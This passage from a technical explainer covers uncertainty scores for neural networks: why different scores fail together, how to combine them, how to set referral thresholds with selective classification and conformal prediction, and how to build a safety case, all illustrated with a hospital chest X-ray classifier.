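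*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures by two thirds, from 387 to 131. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the average would have been about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently.

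Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from flaws in the specification, but Ron and colleagues, who used the same specification, trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of it. For uncertainty scores, the nearest equivalent of a common specification is the training data, and often the network itself.

### Why separate versions fail together

Even if two programmers never influence each other, their programs will tend to fail on the same inputs when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in 1985 by defining the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently. But if one program has failed on an unknown input, that input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

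Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail on a random input is then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is what independence would give. If both programs come from the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which is never negative, so the programs can't do better than independence. With different methods, the covariance can be negative.

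The model applies to uncertainty scores if θ(x) is the probability that a score misses error x. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 200 errors are on faint smudges and 100 are on unfamiliar images. Softmax confidence misses 10% of the errors on smudges and 70% of those on unfamiliar images, or 80 errors in total. The hospital adds a dropout score with the same two miss rates. If the scores are independent within each group, both miss about 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 error on smudges and 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 on unfamiliar images. They therefore share about 50 misses, compared with the 32 expected if they were independent across all 200 errors.

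A distance-based score might have the opposite rates, missing 70% of the errors on smudged images and 10% of those on unfamiliar ones. It would also miss 80 errors in total, so by itself it would be no better than dropout. But it would share only 7 misses with softmax confidence in each group, or 14 in total. That is far below the hospital's break-even point of 51 shared misses, while using dropout as the second score would put the hospital close to that point.

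This is the best argument for combining scores of different kinds, but it depends on rates that the hospital has to measure. Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair from A and B can be worse than two programs from A, however different their failures are. Similarly, a distance-based score that hardly detects errors would be a poor choice to combine with another score.

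Littlewood and Miller also studied how to choose more than two programs. If a system works as long as one of its programs does, and the available methods are equally good, the best choice is to spread the programs as evenly as possible over the methods. Referring a case when any score flags it resembles such a system, so a hospital with four scores would want two based on class probabilities and two based on distance, rather than three and one. No such simple rule holds for majority votes among three programs. Littlewood and colleagues note that a vote among three programs from different methods can even be less reliable than a vote among three from the same method.

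### How much an ensemble's spread adds

The members of a deep ensemble are supposed to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement might provide the second kind of score without computing distances. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this disagreement contains information beyond what each member provides on its own.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p by U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p_c². An ensemble's total uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

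U(p̄) = average of U(p_m) + variance between members

For X-ray B, the two networks returned (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). The average uncertainty of a single network is 0.02 and the variance between the networks is 0.48, which add up to the total of 0.50. If ensembles produced many more predictions like this on unfamiliar images, the variance could reveal errors that a single network's confidence does not.

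Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested the ensembles on shifted images, including newly collected photographs and corrupted ones. The variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones, as earlier work had found. But it was nearly identical for shifted and familiar images with the same average single-network uncertainty. The differences were a few percentage points at most, or not statistically significant.

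The spread had therefore increased because individual networks were less certain. At a given level of certainty, the members disagreed no more than usual. When every member was confident about a shifted image, the spread was typically as low as on a familiar image with equally confident members. This suggests that an ensemble's spread and its members' softmax confidence will miss many of the same errors.

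The shifted images all belonged to classes the networks were trained on, so the result doesn't cover cases like an X-ray of a body part absent from the training data. The result also describes averages, and the spread can still identify individual errors. Kahl and colleagues later found that epistemic scores detected unfamiliar images best on all three of their data sets, which suggests that the spread sometimes adds information, though they tested different shifts.

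The hospital could try to make its networks disagree more. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by largely the same team, examined about 600 ensembles whose training encouraged or discouraged disagreement. Encouraging it improved ensembles of small networks but made ensembles of large ones worse. The researchers' explanation is that most of a large network's predictions are confident and right, and forced disagreement damages those predictions most.

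Combining networks of different designs improved predictions slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though stronger networks disagreed less. These results concern the quality of the combined predictions, so a hospital with a good network might still accept a weaker second one as a separate check if a count showed few errors that both missed.

### Rules for combining two scores

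The hospital could refer an X-ray when either score flags it, only when both do, or when the sum of the two scores crosses a threshold. These rules refer different numbers of X-rays at the same thresholds, so the thresholds in the table are adjusted until each rule refers 1,000. The table uses the same bell-curve model as before, with independent false alarms. "Shared misses" are counted at the original thresholds, where each score alone refers 1,000.

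| Rule | Errors caught, 32 shared misses | Errors caught, 70 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 120 | 120 |
| Either flag | about 142 | about 104 |
| Both flags | about 146 | about 165 |
| Sum of the scores | about 162 | about 148 |

With 70 shared misses, the both-flags rule does best and the either-flag rule does worse than a single score. In that column, the two scores flag nearly the same errors but raise different false alarms, so requiring both flags mainly removes false alarms. The hospital can then lower the thresholds until each score flags about 3,000 X-rays, at which point most of the original shared misses get two flags.

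That column is probably too optimistic. Two scores that rank the errors almost identically are likely to rank the right answers similarly too. If they also raised the same false alarms, requiring both flags would remove none of them. The both-flags rule would then catch about 110 errors, while the either-flag rule would catch nearly 130. The hospital should count the overlap separately for errors and for false alarms before choosing a rule.

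The model also leaves out errors that one score can't detect at all. The X-ray of the woman with the metal rod had a softmax uncertainty of only 0.03 but the largest distance of the ten X-rays in the earlier table. If each score flags its top three, the either-flag rule refers her X-ray and the both-flags rule doesn't. Adding the ranks would tie it with X-ray 5 for third place. The both-flags rule can reduce the radiologist's workload, but either score can prevent a referral by not flagging an X-ray, so the rule is a poor choice if the second score is there to cover a known weakness of the first.

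The hospital can also run a distance check first, referring any X-ray too far from the training data and applying the softmax threshold only to the rest. With fixed thresholds, this refers exactly the same X-rays as the either-flag rule. But the radiologist knows why each X-ray was referred, and the hospital can set the softmax threshold using only images that pass the distance check.

The distance check may use up referrals on unusual X-rays that the network labels correctly. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared ways of ranking test inputs so that the network's mistakes come first. Across four tasks and eight test sets, scores based on softmax probabilities did better than a family of "surprise" measures, which use distance from the training data or likelihood under it. The distance check is therefore worth using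 only if it catches errors that softmax confidence misses, and a high threshold would keep it from taking too much of the radiologist's time.

A learned combination chooses the weights from data. For a softmax uncertainty s and a distance d, logistic regression estimates

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 d)))

and finds the values of b_0, b_1 and b_2 that best fit a set of labelled cases. In the bell-curve model with independent misses, the best possible rule is simply the sum of the two scores, which is why it catches the most errors in the first column. Real scores have different scales and strengths, so equal weights would rarely be right.

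The weights depend on which errors the hospital has collected. If none of its 200 labelled errors involve metal implants or children, distance may get a weight close to zero, and the hospital would lose the protection it wanted from the second score. A simple safeguard is to also refer any case whose distance exceeds a separate limit, whatever its learned score. The hospital also has to test the combination on errors it didn't use for fitting, which leaves fewer for each purpose.

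### Combined scores in language models

Combined scores are already common for language models. CocoaMSP, for example, uses both token probabilities and sampled answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested combined scores on questions designed to make a model uncertain for different reasons.

The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer. For another, any of several answers was right, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third left out something essential, so only a request for clarification counted as right. Five models answered the questions, and the researchers compared 16 uncertainty scores.

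Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It compares the quality of the remaining answers as a system withholds the most uncertain ones, up to 75% of the total. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. These are averages over the five models:

| Score | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single right answer plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
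| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Consistency of sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| CocoaMSP (hybrid) | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Semantic density (hybrid) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

CocoaMSP did slightly better than sequence probability in three of the settings and slightly worse when all the question types were mixed. Differences of 0.005 to 0.016 may not mean much, and a small gain is expected because the two scores rank responses very similarly. Semantic density improved more on sequence probability for questions with a single right answer, but no longer did better when other kinds of question were included.

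Goloburda and colleagues explain this by showing that hybrids have the faults of both their parts. If a question has four equally good answers, the model may give each a probability of 0.25. Any one answer then looks improbable, and repeated samples disagree, so both parts of the hybrid wrongly mark a correct answer as uncertain.

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's language model when a patient had her operation, and the record lists two. Models in the study almost never asked for clarification and usually answered one interpretation with apparent confidence. If the model chooses the same operation every time, the answer has a high probability and the samples agree, so neither part of the hybrid flags it. Averaging the two scores can't reveal the ambiguity, just as it can't reveal other wrong answers that a model confidently repeats.

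The study covered short factual questions and left out reasoning models, so the sizes of these effects may differ in newer systems. It does suggest that the best score to pair with another depends on the model. For Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, stated confidence was the best score when the test included ambiguous questions, so it may catch errors that probability and consistency both miss. But when questions had several right answers, stated confidence performed far worse for the Llama model, so a hospital using it would need to test it on the mix of questions its doctors ask.

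## Setting a referral threshold and keeping it valid

The hospital has to choose the threshold above which an X-ray goes to the radiologist, whichever score or combination of scores it uses. To do this, it needs X-rays that have confirmed diagnoses and were not used in training. It sorts them by uncertainty and computes, for each possible threshold, the share of X-rays the system would label without a radiologist and the error rate among them. If the system labels all 1,000 X-rays of a typical week, the error rate is 5%. If it labels only the 800 least uncertain and these contain 10 errors, the rate is 1.25%.

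The plot of these two numbers is called a risk–coverage curve. (In conformal prediction, discussed below, "coverage" means something else.) The curve can depend heavily on the score. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification in Retinal Disease Screening*, measured what share of eye photographs a network could label by itself with a 5% error rate among those it labeled. For glaucoma, the share was 43.7% with softmax confidence, 17.5% with the spread of a five-member ensemble, and 60.8% with the spread over 20 altered copies of each photograph. Part of the gain from using altered copies may come from better labels, because that method also averages the predictions over the copies. The ensemble's members shared every layer except the last, so fully separate networks might do better. For diabetic retinopathy, no score allowed the network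 to label more than 6.0% of the photographs.

### Limiting the error rate among accepted cases

The hospital may simply have been lucky to find only 10 errors among 800 accepted X-rays. It therefore needs an upper limit on the true error rate. For e errors among m accepted cases, the limit b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{e} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, the hospital's limit is 2.1%. Eight weeks of data with the same error rate, or 80 errors among 6,400 accepted X-rays, would lower it to 1.5%.

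This calculation assumes that the hospital fixed the threshold beforehand. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, that threshold will look good partly because of luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by searching for the threshold in a fixed number of steps and dividing δ among them. With 1,000 labelled cases the search takes ten steps, and dividing δ among them would raise the one-week limit from 2.1% to 2.7%.

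In a test on CIFAR-10, the method set a threshold for a network that classified 93.5% of images correctly. With a target of at most 1% errors at 99.9% confidence, the threshold accepted 78.6% of new images, and 0.92% of those were misclassified. The limit holds for any uncertainty score, but a score that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly lets the network accept fewer cases. On ImageNet, when the network accepted 60% of the images, it misclassified about 10% of them when they were selected by softmax confidence and more than 20% when they were selected by dropout.

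Tightening a threshold can also raise the error rate among the remaining answers if it mostly removes correct ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee that accounts for this.

Weiss and Tonella prefer to set the threshold from right answers alone, because the errors a developer has already seen may not represent those that occur in use. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that the system refers. The hospital's threshold refers 160 of 950 right answers, or 17%. In Weiss and Tonella's tests on corrupted handwritten digits, a rate of 10% with most of the uncertainty scores raised accuracy from 76% to above 95% among the accepted images. But a false-alarm rate doesn't limit how many errors get through, so the hospital would have to measure those separately.

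### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label at a chosen average rate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard version, known as split conformal prediction. With a 10% error allowance, the hospital would do the following:

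1. Take 999 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that the network hasn't trained on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score: one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is number (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900 on the list.
4. For a new X-ray, compute the same score for every possible label, and keep each label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

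Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.20, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.80 to stay in the set. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 then gets a set with one label, while one with 0.70 and 0.30 gets an empty set. Empty sets occur because the network is right 95% of the time, so the procedure has to drop some right answers to reach 90%.

Something similar must have happened in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). The classifier was right on about 99% of images, no set had more than one label, and 79.7% of sets contained the right label, against a target of 80%. About a fifth of the sets must therefore have been empty, although the paper describes the sets as overwhelmingly containing one label.

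A 1% allowance suits the hospital better. The cut-off is then the 990th smallest score. If that is 0.93, a label needs a probability of only 0.07 to enter the set. The X-ray with 0.97 and 0.03 still gets one label, but the one with 0.70 and 0.30 gets both and goes to the radiologist. On average, the set omits the right label for at most 1% of X-rays, so at most 10 wrong labels per 1,000 X-rays enter the record without review.

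### Why the guarantee holds for any score

If a new X-ray comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, its true-label score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with theirs (statisticians call such cases exchangeable). With a 10% allowance, the set contains the true label when this score is among the lowest 900, which has a 90% chance of happening.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the choice of score affects the size and shape of the sets but not their average coverage, which is how often they contain the right answer. Even a random number would work as the hospital's uncertainty score, but the hospital would have to refer 800 X-rays instead of 200 to catch 40 of the 50 errors and stay within the 1% allowance. The 200 it accepted would contain 10 errors, or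 5%, the same error rate as without any referral.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% allowance, the true rate of unreviewed errors will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets.

### Equal guarantees, different patients

Suppose the hospital sets up one conformal procedure with softmax confidence and another with distance. The second always keeps the predicted label in the set and adds the other label when the distance is large enough. Each procedure refers 200 of 1,000 X-rays and lets 10 errors through, so both meet the 1% allowance. If the two scores are unrelated among right answers and among errors, the two lists share about 59 X-rays, of which 27 are false alarms and 32 are errors. The remaining 282 patients, 141 on each list, include the woman with the metal rod and would get a radiologist's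 reading under only one procedure.

The choice of score can also shift errors from one group of patients to another. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 X-rays are of children:

| | Softmax procedure | Distance procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed errors among 950 adults | 2 | 10 |
| Unreviewed errors among 50 children | 8 | 0 |
| Coverage for children | 84% | 100% |
| Coverage for all patients | 99% | 99% |

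Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found this kind of imbalance in images of seven skin conditions. Coverage met its target overall but was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other condition, including melanoma.

A second score can help locate the cases where the first score's guarantee fails. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) grouped ImageNet photographs by the network's confidence and by a separate "trust" score. Overall coverage was 90%, but the coverage gap for these groups was about 10 percentage points. On three other image datasets, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

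The size of the answer sets can change just as much, even with the same network. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, used a network that identified organs in CT images with 93.2% accuracy. Two versions of a conformal method each had 93.2% coverage and gave more than one answer for only 10 of 17,778 images. The right organ was in six of those ten sets with one version and in four with the other. A third version, with a different penalty on large sets, gave several answers for 1,244 images and raised coverage to 95.7%. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but the number of images a doctor would have to check increased more than a hundredfold.

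### Whether a guarantee settles the matter

If the hospital only has to limit its average error rate, and conditions stay the same, it doesn't need to explain why two scores disagree. Once both procedures have a guarantee, it can arguably use the one that refers fewer patients. The evidence partly supports this. At a 90% target, Jebeli and colleagues measured coverage between 86% and 95% for every disease, network and method, although the scores differed greatly in how many photographs they let the network label. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) also found that all its models reached their targets, while the more accurate ones tended to give smaller sets.

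But average coverage is not enough for most safety decisions, because very different results can have the same coverage. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two ways to reach 90% coverage with two classes. In one, 80% of cases get only the right answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get only the wrong one. In the other, 90% get both answers and 10% get only the wrong one, so whenever the model gives only one answer, it is wrong. They therefore advise against using conformal prediction to select reliable answers, and recommend limiting the error rate among accepted cases instead. That limit is also an average over patients, so it could hide the errors among the children.

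Two procedures with equal coverage can differ in how much they help people. Cresswell and colleagues asked members of the public to identify objects in photographs, emotions in Reddit comments and types of names in sentences. Some saw the model's three most likely answers each time, while others saw conformal sets with the same coverage, which contained 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average. People were more accurate with the conformal sets on all three tasks.

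*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that no general method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without producing degenerate sets, such as sets that include every answer. The hospital can guarantee coverage separately for children and adults, but it needs enough calibration cases from each group.

If the hospital refers an X-ray only when both procedures do, their allowances add up, so two 1% allowances guarantee only that unreviewed errors stay below 2%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves the general result.

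### When patients or machines change

All these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Suppose a new children's ward raises the number of children from 50 to 200 in every 1,000 X-rays, while the error rates within each group stay as in the table. The softmax procedure then lets through about 34 errors instead of 10, more than three times its allowance, while the distance procedure lets through about 8. The two procedures looked equally safe on the old mix of patients, and only their disagreement over individual X-rays suggested that a change in the mix might affect them differently.

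Mehrtens and colleagues tested such changes on microscope images of tissue. They trained networks on images from three clinics, and coverage fell below its target on images from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it. Coverage also fell when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of images with tumours, so a bad flu season could invalidate the hospital's threshold.

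Coverage doesn't always fall on new data. When Mehmood and colleagues applied their old cut-offs to blood-cell images from another collection, coverage was 94.1%, 89.8% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, even though accuracy had dropped from 99% to 94%. However, the new collection contained only five common cell types, and the researchers had removed the missing types from the network's possible answers. A laboratory could do this only if it knew which types to expect.

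Some methods try to protect coverage without new labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images using labels from the network itself. This reduced the loss of coverage in their experiments but made the answer sets larger, and the theory assumes a limit on how far the images have changed. Another option is to plan for the worst mix of patients. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that this kept coverage at or above the target in every test environment, whereas the standard method fell short in some. But the worst-case method's coverage was far above the target, which at the hospital would mean many unnecessary referrals.

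### Tracking agreement without labels

Confirmed diagnoses may take weeks, but the hospital has both uncertainty scores as soon as it takes an X-ray. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) takes a related approach with unlabelled data, using changes in the distribution of scores to derive limits on the loss of coverage.

To track agreement, the hospital would record both scores for every X-ray, including those it refers, and keep both thresholds fixed. Each week it would count the X-rays referred on each score and on both, and compute the rank correlation between the scores. It also needs to know how much these numbers normally vary. In the example with 59 shared referrals, the weekly count would fall outside the range of about 45 to 73 by chance in about one week in twenty, even in stable conditions. The hospital might therefore wait for two unusual weeks in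 a row before investigating a small change.

The pattern of changes gives some indication of the cause:

| Change from the normal range | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Only the distance score refers more X-rays | A new machine or more children, but also a harmless change such as a new text label in the corner of each image |
| Only softmax confidence refers more X-rays | More patients with faint, early signs of pneumonia |
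| Both refer more, mostly the same X-rays | A fault that blurs the images |
| No change | Stable conditions, or new errors that neither score detects |

If referrals rise only under the distance score, the hospital could send every X-ray from the new source to the radiologist until it has checked the labels.

A larger share of children can by itself raise the overall rank correlation, as in the earlier example, so a rise isn't necessarily an improvement. The hospital should therefore track the correlation separately for each machine and age group.

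Stable agreement between the two scores is also weak evidence that the threshold is still valid. Suppose a new infection causes pneumonia that barely shows on X-rays. The images would look like those of healthy lungs, so both scores would stay low and their correlation wouldn't change, but the model would mislabel more X-rays. The hospital still needs the random checks of unreferred X-rays described earlier to find such errors.

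People can also deliberately alter an input to lower its uncertainty score, so scores that agree on ordinary data may not agree on inputs altered in this way.

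## What a safety case can claim

Before the hospital lets the network's labels go straight into patients' records, someone has to argue that this is safe. They usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A weak correlation between two uncertainty scores undermines some steps of this argument but not others.

### The hospital's argument

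Safety engineers start with the whole system. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that a neural network can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because it is only a small part of the car, plane or hospital that might hurt someone. The main hazard at the hospital is that a patient with pneumonia is labeled "no pneumonia" and goes home untreated.

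Aravantinos and Schlicht compare uncertainty scores to the mechanisms that detect hardware faults in cars. Engineers list the possible faults, find a way to detect each one while the system runs, and plan a reaction. At the hospital, the fault is a wrong label, the sign of it is a score above the threshold, and the reaction is the radiologist's reading.

A mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it detects. The hospital's threshold catches 40 of the 50 errors in a typical week, so its coverage is 80%. But coverage must be calculated separately for each kind of fault. Suppose the 50 errors consist of 20 missed pneumonias, of which the threshold catches 12, and 30 false alarms, of which it catches 28. Coverage is then 93% for false alarms but only 60% for missed pneumonias, the errors that create the hazard.

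The table sets out the steps that a developer might include in the argument.

| Step | Evidence | Effect of a weak correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of the labels that skip the radiologist are wrong | 80 errors among 6,400 accepted X-rays with confirmed diagnoses | None |
| The radiologist corrects most of the referred errors in time | An audit of readings and waiting times at 200 referrals a week | None |
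| Future X-rays will resemble the test X-rays | Records of machines, patients' ages and seasons | A reason to look at the X-rays that only one score flags |
| A distance-based score catches errors that softmax confidence misses | A count of the errors that both miss | Doesn't settle it either way |
| Another score could replace softmax confidence without a new test | Similar AUROCs for the two scores | Undermines it |
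| A low score shows that this particular patient's label is right | An average over many patients | Undermines it |

The first step still holds when uncertainty measures disagree, because it is a count of errors. The hospital applied one score and one threshold to X-rays with known diagnoses, and 80 of the accepted labels were wrong. That count stays the same even if a distance-based score ranks the same X-rays in a completely different order.

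The replacement step fails because equally good scores can lead to different patients being referred. A developer who changes the score, the dropout rate or the number of networks therefore has to repeat the test, even if the new version has the same AUROC.

A weak correlation also can't show that the detector is independent of the network it checks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report whose text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), makes this independence part of the justification when the detector uses AI. Softmax confidence and a distance-based score both come from the network that produced the label, so whatever causes a wrong label can also lower its uncertainty score. The radiologist is more independent than either, provided she reads the X-ray without first seeing the network's label.

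### Claims that a test can contradict

Developers sometimes claim that a model "knows when it is uncertain". No test could contradict this claim, because it doesn't specify a score, a threshold or a group of patients. The two scores for the woman with the metal rod, for example, give opposite results, and the claim doesn't specify which one to use. Even if both scores indicated confidence, the answer could be wrong, as Chen and colleagues argue can happen when a language model is consistently wrong.

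*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of requirements users might set. One is that a network should not outline structures on a CT scan unless it is "99.5% certain". To test that, a developer first has to decide which score measures certainty, then check that answers with a score of 99.5% are right that often. Another is that fewer than one in 10,000 products should leave a factory with a defect that the automated inspection missed. This is easier to test because an inspector can count defects without deciding how to measure certainty.

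The hospital's claim should be closer to the factory's:

> For adult X-rays taken on the hospital's two current machines, fewer than 2% of the labels that no radiologist reviews are wrong (95% confidence). This applies to the tested version of the network, with softmax confidence as the score and the threshold set before the test.

The claim is limited to a named network because the same score can work in one network and fail in another. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues compared five methods on handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. In a large network, repeated dropout runs gave almost identical outputs on all three data sets, even with extra dropout layers. On the everyday objects, softmax confidence was also much less useful for removing errors in the large network than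 in a small one.

They measured safety by the remaining error rate, the share of all cases in which the model is wrong but certain enough to skip the fallback. The remaining accuracy rate is the share in which it is right and certain enough. With the everyday objects, a suitable threshold reduced the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% and left a remaining accuracy rate of 75%. The system therefore answered 77% of the cases itself, and about 2.6% of those answers were wrong.

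A safety case can report errors in accepted cases as a share of all cases (the remaining error rate) or as a share of accepted cases, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. At the hospital's current threshold, the remaining error rate is 1% and the error rate among accepted cases is 1.25%. Suppose a stricter threshold accepted only 400 of 1,000 X-rays, with 8 errors. The remaining error rate would fall to 0.8%, but the error rate among accepted cases would rise to 2%. A doctor who has to act on an accepted label needs the error rate among accepted cases.

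A given uncertainty score may not be able to achieve some target error rates. On the traffic signs, softmax confidence did surprisingly well, but the other methods could reduce the remaining error further. This may be because Henne and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of 0.005 and stopped short of 1, so they could not remove errors with a confidence above 0.995. A developer who promises a very low error rate should show that some threshold achieves it while still accepting a useful number of cases.

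### How many cases a claim needs

If a system's true error rate is r, the probability of finding no errors in n independent accepted cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the developer needs this probability to be at most 0.05. For a rate of 0.1%, 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05, so the developer needs about 3,000 error-free accepted cases. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives approximately the number of cases needed. The factory's target of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 inspected products with no errors.

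Referred cases don't count towards the total. If the system refers a fifth of its cases, 3,000 accepted cases require about 3,750 cases overall.

A test that allows no errors is hard to pass, even for a good system. The last column of the table gives the probability that a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the claimed limit, passes the test.

| Errors allowed | Accepted cases needed to support a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
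|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 77% |

The developer has to choose the row before the test. A developer who plans for 3,000 cases, finds one error and then extends the test to 4,700 gets two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

The hospital cannot claim an error rate of 0.1%, since it would expect about 37 errors in 3,000 accepted X-rays. It can claim 2%, because 80 errors in 6,400 give an upper limit of 1.5%. That claim covers only adults. If the hospital wanted to claim 0.1% for children and accepted 40 of their X-rays a week, collecting 3,000 would take about a year and a half.

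The confirmed diagnoses also have to have a lower error rate than the one in the claim. If 0.5% of them are wrong, a set of 3,000 contains about 15 wrong diagnoses, and even a perfect network would appear to make about 15 errors. The test can also miss real errors if the radiologists who made the diagnoses saw the network's label first, because they may have accepted some of its mistakes.

TR 5469 takes a similar statistical approach, describing how developers can derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the confidence they need. It also notes that testing gives only a confidence limit on the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the limit holds only if the test data is similar enough to the data in use.

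It suggests including more rare but serious events in the data, so that their frequency reflects the risk. The hospital could do this by adding many X-rays from patients with severe pneumonia. But the test set's overall error rate would then no longer apply to the hospital's usual mix of patients. The hospital would have to report severe cases separately, or weight the results by how common each group is.

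### From errors to harm

An error rate alone does not measure safety. TR 5469 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Whether a wrong label leads to harm depends on the kind of mistake and what the doctors do next.

Of the hospital's 10 unreviewed errors a week, 8 are missed pneumonias and 2 are false alarms. Suppose the treating doctor notices half of the missed cases from the patients' symptoms, and one in ten of the remaining patients becomes seriously ill because of the delay. The errors then seriously harm 8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4 patients a week, or about 21 a year.

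Suppose another score lets through 14 errors, 4 of them missed pneumonias and 10 false alarms. The error rate among 800 accepted X-rays rises from 1.25% to 1.75%, but the number of patients seriously harmed by missed pneumonia falls to about 10 a year. Choosing by error rate alone would therefore mean choosing the score that leaves more patients seriously harmed by missed pneumonia. The hospital would also have to weigh the harm to patients who get antibiotics they don't need.

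Referral can also cause harm. If referrals doubled at the hospital, as they did for Sadib and colleagues' thyroid system, a patient whose label was correct might wait an extra day for treatment because her X-ray was in the radiologist's queue.

*Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely uncertainty and safety are related in drones and walking robots. It uses "uncertainty" to mean visibly erratic behaviour, such as rapid changes of heading, rather than the uncertainty of a network's output. In both cases, the problem is how to predict danger from a warning sign.

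The drone data came from 1,498 simulated flights, which the researchers cut into short windows. A window counted as unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The experts' labels of uncertain behaviour had a correlation of 0.885 with these safety labels. The uncertainty scores that a network predicted from the flight data had a correlation of only 0.449 with safety.

The predicted scores may well have been worse than the experts' labels, but the drop from 0.885 to 0.449 doesn't measure by how much, because the two figures are different statistics. The first compares two yes-or-no labels and can reach 1 if they match perfectly. The second compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no label, and its maximum is lower when unsafe windows are rare. If 3% of windows are unsafe, roughly the share in the drone data, a score with a bell-shaped distribution that ranks every unsafe window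 above every safe one has a correlation of only about 0.40 with the label.

For a robot walking through a forest, where "unsafe" meant stuck, the correlation did not drop. The two values were 0.510 and 0.517. The uncertainty labels came from a simple rule about horizontal acceleration, and the network received acceleration data as input, so it could probably reproduce the rule quite closely.

Even a perfect measure of erratic behaviour would not measure danger. Ayotunde and colleagues give examples of a drone that flies smoothly but too close to an obstacle, and of one that swerves with plenty of room. At the hospital, these correspond to a confident wrong label and an uncertain right one.

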